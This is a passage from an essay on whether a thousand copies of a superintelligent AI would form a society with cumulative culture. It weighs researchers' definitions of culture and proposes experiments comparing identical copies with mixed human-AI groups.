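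Copies can stop being identical, though, and whether they count as a society depends on what happens after they start. If each explores a different idea, reports to the original and then shuts down, they are hard to distinguish from one agent making a thousand sets of notes. *Superminds Test* treats any number of agents that never read one another's work as equivalent to independent agents.

If each copy read the other 999 copies' reports at five minutes a report, it would need about 83 hours. The copies would probably have to specialise, write summaries and choose whose work to trust. Each would then rely on discoveries it had not made, as people do.

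Suppose the copies keep working for months with separate memories, improve on one another's methods, and start new copies from the most successful ones. This process would meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's requirements for cumulative culture, and one of the copies might learn something that exposes the original false belief. It would be odd to deny that the copies had become a society just because they started as one agent.

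Copies of a superintelligent agent could also stay almost identical. Genewein and colleagues note that AIs with the same design can share what they learn directly, for example by averaging the changes training makes to their networks. Each copy would then benefit from the others' experience without reading a report. But the more the copies share, the less they differ, and the less likely one is to notice a mistake the others have missed.

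### Disputes about the word

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how the copies behave. Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they deliberately avoid precisely separating individuals from groups. Evans and colleagues see a society even in the debates inside one model. The two groups of researchers could agree on what the thousand copies do but still disagree about whether to count them as one mind or many.

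The answer also depends on what "culture" means. Genewein and colleagues define the AI equivalent of cultural evolution to include any stored output that saves effort later, whether the same agent uses it or another does. They give AlphaZero as an example, because each version learned from games that earlier versions had played. By this definition, almost any capable agent would need culture, because otherwise it would have to work everything out again each time. If culture has to come from other agents, AlphaZero had none, unless its earlier versions count as other agents.

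Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words the same way. Researchers could stop the messages between the copies and measure how much progress slowed. They could also replace half the copies with people or differently trained AIs, at the same total cost, to see whether the group did better. Levy and Evans would expect the mixed group to do better on hard problems, while Yudkowsky would probably rather spend the money on a better-designed agent. Genewein and colleagues say that how much identical models can gain from working together is an open question.

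The results might well differ between fields. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a false step within minutes even if every copy believes it. In battery research, a false belief shared by all the copies could survive until someone runs an experiment that disproves it, and the copies might all fail to think of that experiment.
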